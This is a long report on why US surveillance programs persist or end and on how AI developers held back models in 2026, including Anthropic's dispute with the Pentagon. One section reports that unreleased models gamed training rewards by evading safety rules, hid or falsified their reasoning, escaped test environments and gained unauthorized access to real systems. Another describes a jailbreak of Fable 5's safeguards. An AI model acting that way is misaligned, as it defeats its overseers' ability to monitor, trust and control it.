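Section 702 collection also seems to be cheap. A slide leaked by Snowden listed the cost of collecting from internet companies as about $20 million a year. The call-records program cost roughly $25 million a year and yielded 15 reports in all, while the NSA issued thousands of Section 702 reports a year that contained information about Americans. The slide probably left out a good deal, including analysts' time, but Section 702 still produced far more reports.

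Officials have published some of Section 702's successes. They have said the NSA spent two years tracking Hajji Iman, the second-in-command of ISIS, almost entirely through the program before American forces killed him in 2016. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, also credits the program with 95 percent of the FBI's "technical reporting" on cyber threats and 53 percent of its technical reporting on China.

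Such shares are weaker evidence than they look because they do not show what the agencies would have missed without the program. For example, more than 60 percent of the president's daily briefing is said to rely on Section 702. An item based on an intercepted email, a satellite photograph and an informant could count toward that figure even if the photograph and the informant would have been enough.

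Critics mostly accept that collection against foreigners is useful, but they doubt the value of searching the results for information about Americans. In 2023 all five members of PCLOB agreed that the program was valuable, but the three-member majority said the government had given little justification for the FBI's nearly five million searches between 2019 and 2022. The majority wanted the FISA court to approve such searches.

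The board's latest assessment is more favorable but carries less weight. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) found that Section 702 still provided significant intelligence and that recent reforms had improved compliance. But it is a staff report, issued in April when Beth Williams was the only member left. The board normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

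### The FBI cut its searches and kept the power

The FBI receives part of what the NSA collects under Section 702, and its agents can search that data for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. For years they ran these searches carelessly. A FISA court opinion released in 2023 described improper searches for people arrested during the 2020 protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

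In the year to November 2021, the official count of these searches was nearly three million. Agents had run a large share of them in batches, looking for possible victims of foreign hackers. The FBI then changed its software so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches. The count fell to 119,383 in 2022 and 57,094 in 2023.

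Congress came close to going further. In April 2024 an amendment that would have required a warrant for most searches failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress instead passed an act that wrote the FBI's internal rules into law. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favors a warrant requirement, agents must record a reason for each search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit the results.

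The FBI counted 5,518 searches in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025 (December 2024 to November 2025). The Record noted that the letter reporting the 2025 figure to Congress did not explain the rise. The intelligence director's office wrote that searches had "slightly increased", although they had risen by a third. The 2025 total was still 94 percent below the 2022 level.

The count for 2024 is also too low. In August of that year, Justice Department reviewers learned that the FBI had a filtering tool whose searches nobody counted. According to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), an agent picked a case file or an account from a menu and could then pull up the communications of particular people who had been in contact with foreign targets. The FBI had treated this as sorting results it already had, but the Justice Department decided that each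 selection was a new search of the raw data. The FBI switched the tool off. Some of the apparent increase in 2025 may therefore be searches that agents would have run through the tool a year earlier.

The FBI now follows the latest search rules 98.5 percent of the time, according to a sympathetic summary of the PCLOB staff report on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). If that rate applied to all 7,413 searches in 2025, about 110 broke the rules. The staff also worried that agents had become reluctant to run searches they should run and might miss threats as a result. Nobody has published a case in which this happened.

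The FBI gave up more than 90 percent of a controversial use within three years but kept its full legal power to resume it. The NSA similarly dropped "about" collection in 2017 and kept the rest of Section 702. In both cases, officials could offer critics a smaller program. They had much less to offer with the phone archive, because they had argued for years that it worked only if it was complete.

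A court may yet narrow the searches further. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes the first ruling that officials need a warrant, or an established exception, to search Section 702 data for information about an American. The case is before a federal appeals court in New York. Even if the ruling stands, it would limit what officials can do with messages they already hold, but not the collection itself.

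### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 reached its expiry date because Democrats distrusted one official. In late April 2026, Congress extended the provision for 45 days. Senator Ron Wyden, its most persistent critic, agreed after intelligence committee leaders promised to press for publication of a FISA court opinion, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official without a security clearance, as acting director of national intelligence.

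Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of Section 702, told The Washington Times (2026) that giving Pulte access to the program's data was like putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old boy". Some Republicans were uneasy too. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said, "We don't need a weaponized DNI," according to Michigan Public. On 5 June, Senate Democrats blocked debate on a renewal. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) called on them to reverse that decision. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the House failed to pass a short extension on 11 June and left for a recess. The law expired the next day.

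Collection continued because the 2008 act keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The FISA court's latest approval, dated 17 March 2026, lets the agencies continue collecting until 17 March 2027. They can still demand data from companies under that approval, and the court still supervises them.

Some commentators expected companies to refuse to cooperate once the law expired. The Congressional Research Service thought they had little room to do so. The 2008 act preserves the companies' protection from lawsuits, and the FISA court can hold a company in contempt if it disobeys. In 2008 the court ruled that it could enforce a demand issued to Yahoo under the temporary law that preceded Section 702, even though that law had since expired. The government had threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day.

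This sunset put little pressure on Congress to decide, because lawmakers could vote against renewal in June knowing that the agencies would lose nothing for nine months. The deadline that matters is next March, after which the government would generally need an ordinary FISA order for each target. Many current targets would not meet the probable-cause standard for such orders, because Section 702 requires only that a foreigner abroad be likely to have useful intelligence. The FISA court would also have far too many applications to review. It handled about 2,000 in its busiest years, and at that rate it would need about 175 years to get through 349,823 targets.

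In November, the director of national intelligence and the heads of the CIA and the Justice Department wrote to Congress asking it to restore Section 702. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, they warned that delay would endanger people in the United States and troops abroad. Some senior Democrats agreed. Their party had just won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Baratta quoted Himes as saying that unless Congress acted before January, "it's going to be a very different 702". Wyden preferred to wait for that different version. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that Wyden had never felt so close to real reform, but still wanted "a FISA program that would ensure both liberty and security".

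Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter in which 27 groups opposed this plan and called for a warrant requirement and a ban on buying Americans' data from brokers. The question was apparently still open on 4 December, though the latest published account of the negotiations dated from 18 November. EFF took the hardest line, arguing that Congress should let the authority expire if it would not require a warrant.

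Wyden said that the FISA court had found "major compliance problems" in March. According to CyberScoop, the court approved the program for another year but blocked certain tools for analyzing communications, and the Justice Department appealed. The court had again let agencies collect the data while restricting how they use it. On 24 November, the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the court's opinion, but lawmakers may have to vote before the public has seen it.

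### Why agencies hold on to programs

Section 702 may have survived on its merits, but the NSA also kept the phone archive for 14 years and took more than three years to drop its successor, though both produced little. Researchers have offered several reasons why officials keep such programs.

Margo Schlanger, a University of Michigan law professor who once ran the civil rights office at the Homeland Security Department, blamed "intelligence legalism." In *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015), she argued that American surveillance had come to depend on rules with the force of law, a court that enforces some of them, and influential lawyers inside the agencies. Once officials in this system decide a program is lawful, they tend to treat the matter as closed, and nobody has the job of asking whether the intelligence is worth the intrusion. By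 2013 the NSA had some 300 people working on compliance, but it didn't appoint its first civil liberties and privacy officer until January 2014.

Her account fits what happened to the phone archive in 2009. Judge Walton asked whether the program was worth keeping, but the NSA worked mainly on finding and fixing violations, and the collection continued. Her account also fits the FBI's searches, because their 98.5 percent compliance rate measures how often agents recorded a reason and got approval, not whether the searches found anything.

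Schlanger did not want to abolish the legal rules, which she credited with curbing the lawless surveillance of earlier decades. But the rules can do more than she acknowledged. "About" collection ended because of a dispute over rules, and in 2011 the burden of satisfying the FISA court helped make the email program seem not worth the trouble. Legalism may more often delay people from asking whether a program is worth running than stop them from asking at all.

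The older argument that government bodies of every kind almost never die is too strong. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman, in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), found that 148 of 175 organizations inside federal departments in 1923, or 85 percent, still existed 50 years later. But he started with organizations that already existed in 1923, so he left out those that had failed young. David Lewis (2002) followed every federal agency created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62 percent had ended by 1997. A change of political control made an ending more likely.

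*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, found that domestic spending programs were more vulnerable when the sitting Congress differed politically from the one that had created them. Himes was making the same calculation in November. None of these studies covered secret collection programs, though, and secrecy should make programs last longer because few outsiders know enough to campaign against them.

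Money already spent can also keep a program alive. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) gave some buyers of theater season tickets an unexpected discount. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season than those who had paid less for the same tickets. Barry Staw (1976) had business students play executives dividing up a research budget. Students whose own earlier choice had turned out badly put more new money into it than students who had inherited the choice.

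This bias is hard to tell from good sense, because a system may cost little to run for another year once an agency has built it. A program that would not be worth starting can therefore be worth continuing. The call-records program lost that advantage when the phone companies' data turned out to be unreliable, because the NSA would have had to spend more to repair the program.

Fear of blame also helps keep programs running. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. An official who closes a useless program gets little thanks, and if an attack follows, investigators will ask about the closure even if the program could not have helped. The three officials warned members of Congress in their November letter that delay could lead to deaths,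 which makes the risk of blame explicit for those members.

Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, wrote in *The Terror Presidency* (2007) that officials feared being blamed for the next attack but also feared being investigated later for going too far. The fear of investigation grew after the Snowden leak in June 2013, and later that summer the Justice Department had the DEA suspend its phone program.

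Another problem is that agencies can feel compelled to defend unproductive programs, as Adam Klein, then PCLOB's chairman, warned in his 2020 statement attached to the board's review of the call-records program. If critics treat every closure as an admission of fault, an agency's safest course is to insist that everything it does is vital. The NSA's leaders did roughly this in 2013, when they publicly defended the phone archive while some of their own managers wanted to end it.

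The NSA also risked losing a legal power by being frank in 2019. It stopped using its power to collect call records, and the following March Congress let that power expire. The NSA had recommended this, so it probably did not feel punished. But an agency that wanted to pause a program and keep the legal option might conclude that it should go on collecting a little.

### Ten decisions compared

The table compares five endings with five decisions to continue. The phone archive appears twice because it survived one crisis but not the next. The table leaves out halts that lasted only months. It also leaves out the promises about allied leaders' phones and vaccination programs, because they concerned particular targets and methods.

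British agencies collected phone companies' records in bulk for more than a decade before the government admitted it in November 2015. A tribunal later ruled that the practice had been unlawful until that admission. Parliament kept the power anyway, after David Anderson, the barrister who reviewed Britain's terrorism laws, studied about 60 secret case histories of bulk powers and reported in 2016 that the alternatives were often slower or less effective.

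The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program lets the US Treasury search records of international bank transfers held by SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. Newspapers exposed the program in 2006. The European Parliament blocked an agreement on US access to the data in February 2010, then approved a revised version that July that required the European police agency to check American requests. Hemisphere was a service in which AT&T searched its own call records for the police.

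| Program and outcome | Yield | Cost | Compliance failures | Public at the time? | Legal deadline | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk internet metadata, ended 2011 | Low | Unpublished | Severe | No | 90-day court orders | Yes |
| DEA phone records, ended 2013 | Unmeasured | Unpublished | Never audited | No, but officials feared it | None | Yes |
| Bulk phone records, ended 2015 | Low | Unpublished | Severe | Yes | June 2015 | Yes |
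| "About" collection, ended 2017 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Severe | Yes | April 2017, set by the court | Partial |
| Call detail records, ended 2019 | Very low | Over $100 million | Severe | Yes | December 2019 | Partial |
| Bulk phone records, kept in 2009 | Low | Unpublished | Severe | No | 90-day court orders | Only with a new law |
| Section 702 collection from companies, kept | High | About $20 million a year | Severe | Yes | Every few years | No |
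| British bulk phone records, kept | High, said the reviewer | Unpublished | Unlawful until 2015 | Yes | None | Slower or weaker |
| Bank-transfer records, kept | High, said officials | Unpublished | No major ones known | Yes | 2010 vote | No |
| Hemisphere, kept until about 2024 | Unmeasured | Unpublished | Unknown | Yes | None | Yes, but slower |

No single pressure was enough to end a program. Four of the five surviving programs kept running after they were exposed, at least for years. Severe violations did not stop the phone archive in 2009 or Section 702 at any time. Congress repeatedly renewed Section 702 when it was due to expire, and collection continued even after Congress let it lapse in 2026. The phone archive continued despite its low yield while its director believed in it. Police could have used ordinary subpoenas instead of Hemisphere, but they used Hemisphere because it was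 faster.

The effect of cost is nearly impossible to test because figures are public for only two of the ten cases. Those two programs cost about the same per year but had opposite outcomes, which suggests that agencies care more about what they get for the money than about how much they spend.

The only factor present in all five endings was that the agency had at least a partial substitute. Severe violations and a legal deadline are each documented in four endings, and low yield and public exposure in three each. The DEA's program is the one without documented severe violations or a legal deadline. Nobody had audited its searches, but officials there had serious legal doubts about the program.

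The result for substitutes is weaker than it sounds because it depends heavily on what counts as a substitute. PCLOB thought in 2014 that the government could have met its needs by asking phone companies about particular suspects. On that view, the NSA already had a substitute in 2009, when it kept the archive. Section 702 also has partial substitutes, such as interception abroad and individual court orders. The programs differ in how adequate their substitutes are, and officials who want to keep a program have a strong incentive to call the alternatives inadequate.

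The decision to end a program may also have led to its replacement. Congress created the call-records power in 2015 because it had decided to end bulk collection and wanted to soften the loss. The DEA turned to searches by the phone companies after it suspended its archive. Only the email program clearly had a replacement before it ended. The alternatives to the call-records program had existed all along, so they cannot explain why the NSA stopped it in 2019 rather than 2016.

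### Rival readings of the same cases

The agencies' defenders can read the table as a record of sensible choices, since the programs that reviewers found valuable survived and the ones they found nearly useless ended. PCLOB's two reviews of 2014 are good evidence for this reading, because the same people came to opposite conclusions about two NSA programs. But the choices were slow. The phone archive ran for six years after the NSA's own staff first proposed replacing it, and ended only after a leak, a court ruling and an act of Congress.

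Critics can answer that the outcomes depended on the power of the people whose data was collected, not on the programs' value. The phone archive held records on nearly every American, who could vote and sue. Section 702 targets foreigners abroad, who can do neither, and the Americans in its databases seldom learn of it. This explains why the courts put more pressure on the phone archive than on Section 702. The British case counts against power as a general explanation, since the British agencies' archive held voters' records and Parliament kept it. Anderson may have been easier to persuade than PCLOB, or the British records may have been better, since they included mobile phones' locations and the NSA's archive did not.

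A third explanation is that agencies keep a program out of habit until something makes it harder to continue, and then compare it with the best alternative. This fits all ten cases fairly well. The call-records program became harder to continue because of bad data, the email program because of monthly reports to the court, and the DEA's program because of the threat of a lawsuit. Section 702 has several times come to require more staff and political effort, but the agencies had nothing comparable to replace it with, so they accepted the burden. The NSA did the same for the phone archive in 2009 because its leaders thought it irreplaceable.

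That reading was formed after looking at the cases, which weakens it. Six factors that can each be present or absent combine in 64 ways, and ten decisions can't rule out many of those combinations. The decisions also aren't independent, since six involve the NSA and a single leak affected most of those made after 2013. Whether a case counts as an ending or a survival is also partly a matter of choice. The end of "about" collection is treated here as an ending, but someone studying Section 702 as a whole would call it part of that program's survival.

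Chance could also produce this pattern. If only 80 percent of all endings involved a substitute, five endings picked at random would all involve one about a third of the time. These five were not picked at random, since they are the ones outsiders found out about. Agencies may have closed dozens of dull programs without replacing them, and nobody had cause to leak the reasons.

The expiry of the court's approval in March 2027 will provide a new case. If Congress lets the approval run out and the government finds no other way to follow most of its targets, an agency will have lost a program it values without a substitute. That did not happen in any of the five endings.

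## What AI developers have held back, and why

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced a powerful new model and declined to sell it to the public. The company was already in court with the US Defense Department over its refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The military had been using Claude for over a year.

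An AI developer can hold back in three ways:

1. It can decide not to build a system. Then nobody has the capability, including the company.
2. It can build a system and keep it inside the company, or give it only to chosen customers. The company can still use it.
3. It can sell a system and forbid some lawful uses. The customer then has the capability, and often only a contract limits what it does.

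A company gives up the most when it decides not to build a model, but outsiders can rarely confirm such a decision because a model that was never trained has no users and leaves few traces. Nearly all documented cases concern limits on a model's release or use.

### GPT-2 and Facebook's face recognition

In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. The company published only a small version because, it said, people could use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. No law or regulator is known to have required OpenAI to hold back the full model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

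Two recent Brown University graduates had already published a copy of similar size in August, using about $50,000 of computing. The delay gave other people roughly six months to prepare for such models. OpenAI could not have gained much more time by waiting, because others could build a similar model cheaply.

In November 2021 Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it would shut down the system it had used for years to recognize people's faces in photos and videos on Facebook, and delete the face data of more than a billion users. It cited public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It had recently paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit by users in Illinois, who said it had collected their face data without the consent that state law requires. The system's legality was therefore in dispute, and keeping it could have led to more lawsuits.

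Meta said at the time that face recognition could still be useful for narrower purposes. In October 2024 it began testing the technology again, to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people get back into locked accounts. It extended the tests to Britain and the European Union the next year. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses, which would go well beyond those uses.

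### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to a group of partners, under the name Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before others had similar tools. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model it was not selling.

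Some people suspected that the restriction was marketing. InfoQ (2026) quoted online commenters who compared the announcement with GPT-2's, and one who doubted that the model was good value for anything except finding flaws. The restriction did bring Anthropic attention. But the NSA reportedly began using Mythos within weeks, while the government was fighting Anthropic in court, which suggests that the model's abilities were real.

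Anthropic appears to have made this decision itself. It briefed senior officials before giving outsiders access, but no agency is known to have asked it to hold the model back. The company lost sales, although it could still use the model and offer it to partners.

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy, was the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. These safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like attempts to attack a computer. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. Within about two months, the company had gone from withholding a whole model to withholding some of a model's capabilities.

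### The withdrawal that Anthropic did not choose

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, issued under export-control law, covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

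The order did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, or a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. With it, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could write the same code, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5.

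Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over one narrow example would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process set out in law, with clear technical standards. The detailed public account of the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it look minor.

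The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

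### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6 and Astra

While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House offices that handle cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

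Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. In its announcement, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*, the company said it believed in broad access and was starting with a small group at the government's request. The Information reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff that agreeing to the request was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the company was unhappy about the delay but expected it to be temporary.

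OpenAI could legally have refused, since President Trump's executive order of that month had set up only a voluntary process. But the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. Altman's explanation to staff also suggests that OpenAI wanted to avoid a longer delay and did not think the model was too dangerous to sell. The company released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, two days after announcing that it had the administration's approval.

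OpenAI's next delay looks more like its own choice. In August it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest on its risk scale. Altman said that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). (Alignment means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend.) On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said it would release the model broadly soon but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

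The delays of 2026 were much shorter than GPT-2's:

| Model | How long the public waited | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Nine months | OpenAI | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Two months, for a successor with safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic built stronger safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 days, after a three-day release | Commerce Department | New classifier and promises to the government |
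| GPT-5.6 | 13 days | OpenAI, at the White House's request | The administration approved the release |
| Astra | At least two weeks | OpenAI | New safety practices and limits on cyber use |

Short delays can still help if people use the time to fix software or test safeguards. But they cost a company far less than giving up a product would, so they are weak evidence that it would give one up.

### Models that stay inside the company

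A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called "Model 2", which its staff used "heavily" for programming and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to sell it. Model 2 shows that the public can't judge what a company is using from what it sells. It is not good evidence of restraint, because Anthropic said that it routinely trains experimental models that it does not intend to release.

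By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were divided over what to do with such models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely.

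Mills's sources gave two main technical reasons. First, developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at earning the reward by cheating, such as by getting around a safety rule. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version.

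Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use. Others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people who knew the models feared that management would put profits first.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility began in training. Events that year support this. Unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that summer that their models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). Both companies paused some testing while they added safeguards.

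Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But in the responses she published, the companies did not deny the main point.

Anthropic also told Mills that it had delayed pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model, to improve security for a recent system. This is the closest either company came to deciding not to build a model, but it was only a delay, and nobody outside Anthropic can check how long it lasted or what it cost.

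### The dispute over lawful military uses

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing them to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), both bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and could not change a model or switch it off once the military had it.

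The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accepted these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, while discussing a new deployment, it told the company to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept the two bans.

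Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave mainly technical reasons for the weapons ban. He told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for a task where a mistake could kill people. His objection to surveillance was more about the law. Anthropic argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, agencies can buy location records, and a capable model could combine them into a detailed picture of a person's life.

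According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. They could also have interpreted "mass surveillance" differently. A department lawyer could regard a search of purchased records as lawful intelligence work, while Anthropic might consider it a breach of contract.

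The government's best argument was about dependence on a supplier. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its bans but expected officials to call the company in real time to request them. Commanders could not reasonably wait for a supplier's permission during a battle. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the department that the company did not object. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump research group, that a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" creates uncertainty when the military depends on its product.

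Anthropic answered that it was not asking for the power to approve operations and that the department could buy from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that the company's lawyer said again at a May 2026 hearing that the government could stop buying Claude.

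### The government's response

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

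The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

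Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that, hours after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide the military with models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the agreement left room for surveillance of Americans. Altman soon said the company would add a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI therefore obtained some written limits without losing the contract, although it had accepted the principle that Anthropic had rejected.

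*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department was close to replacing Claude in its classified work. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the two uses but did not deny the military a capable model.

Anthropic told the courts that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It also gained some customers. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* noted that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the refusal. But the company could not have counted on that when it was deciding in February whether to refuse.

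### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and exceeded its authority under the 2010 law Hegseth had cited. That law concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could secretly control Claude after delivering it.

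Lin thought the government's own conduct undermined its case. Days before the government called Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security. Officials later discussed how to use Mythos in sensitive work. Lin did not rule that the military had to accept Anthropic's terms, and both sides agreed that the department could choose its suppliers.

The second designation rested on a 2018 procurement law, and a federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to it. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of disrupting the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

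On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the decision supported limits on Claude within the military and in contractors' work for it.

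Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would give the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad intent (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, since the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

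Under current law, a company may refuse to sell its model for a lawful use, and the government may stop buying from that company. The courts have not yet decided what else the government may do to punish the refusal.

### Promises to pause

Several developers have promised in writing to stop or delay work on a model if it becomes too dangerous. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards and committed the company to pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to protect them.

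In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. The new version separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the option of delaying a model, mainly if it was leading the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also added regular public risk reports. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going.

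The revised scaling policy, which came out on the day Amodei met with Hegseth, is separate from the usage policy that contained the two bans on military use. The scaling policy deals with catastrophic risks from powerful models. Anthropic weakened a promise in the scaling policy in the same week that it accepted heavy losses to keep the bans.

Other companies had already loosened their promises. In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles, dropping a pledge not to build weapons or surveillance that violated international norms. Its executives cited global competition and said that democracies should lead in AI. Human Rights Watch responded that voluntary principles were no substitute for binding law. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines the "critical" level Astra later reached. The revision let the company relax its requirements if a competitor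 released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision.

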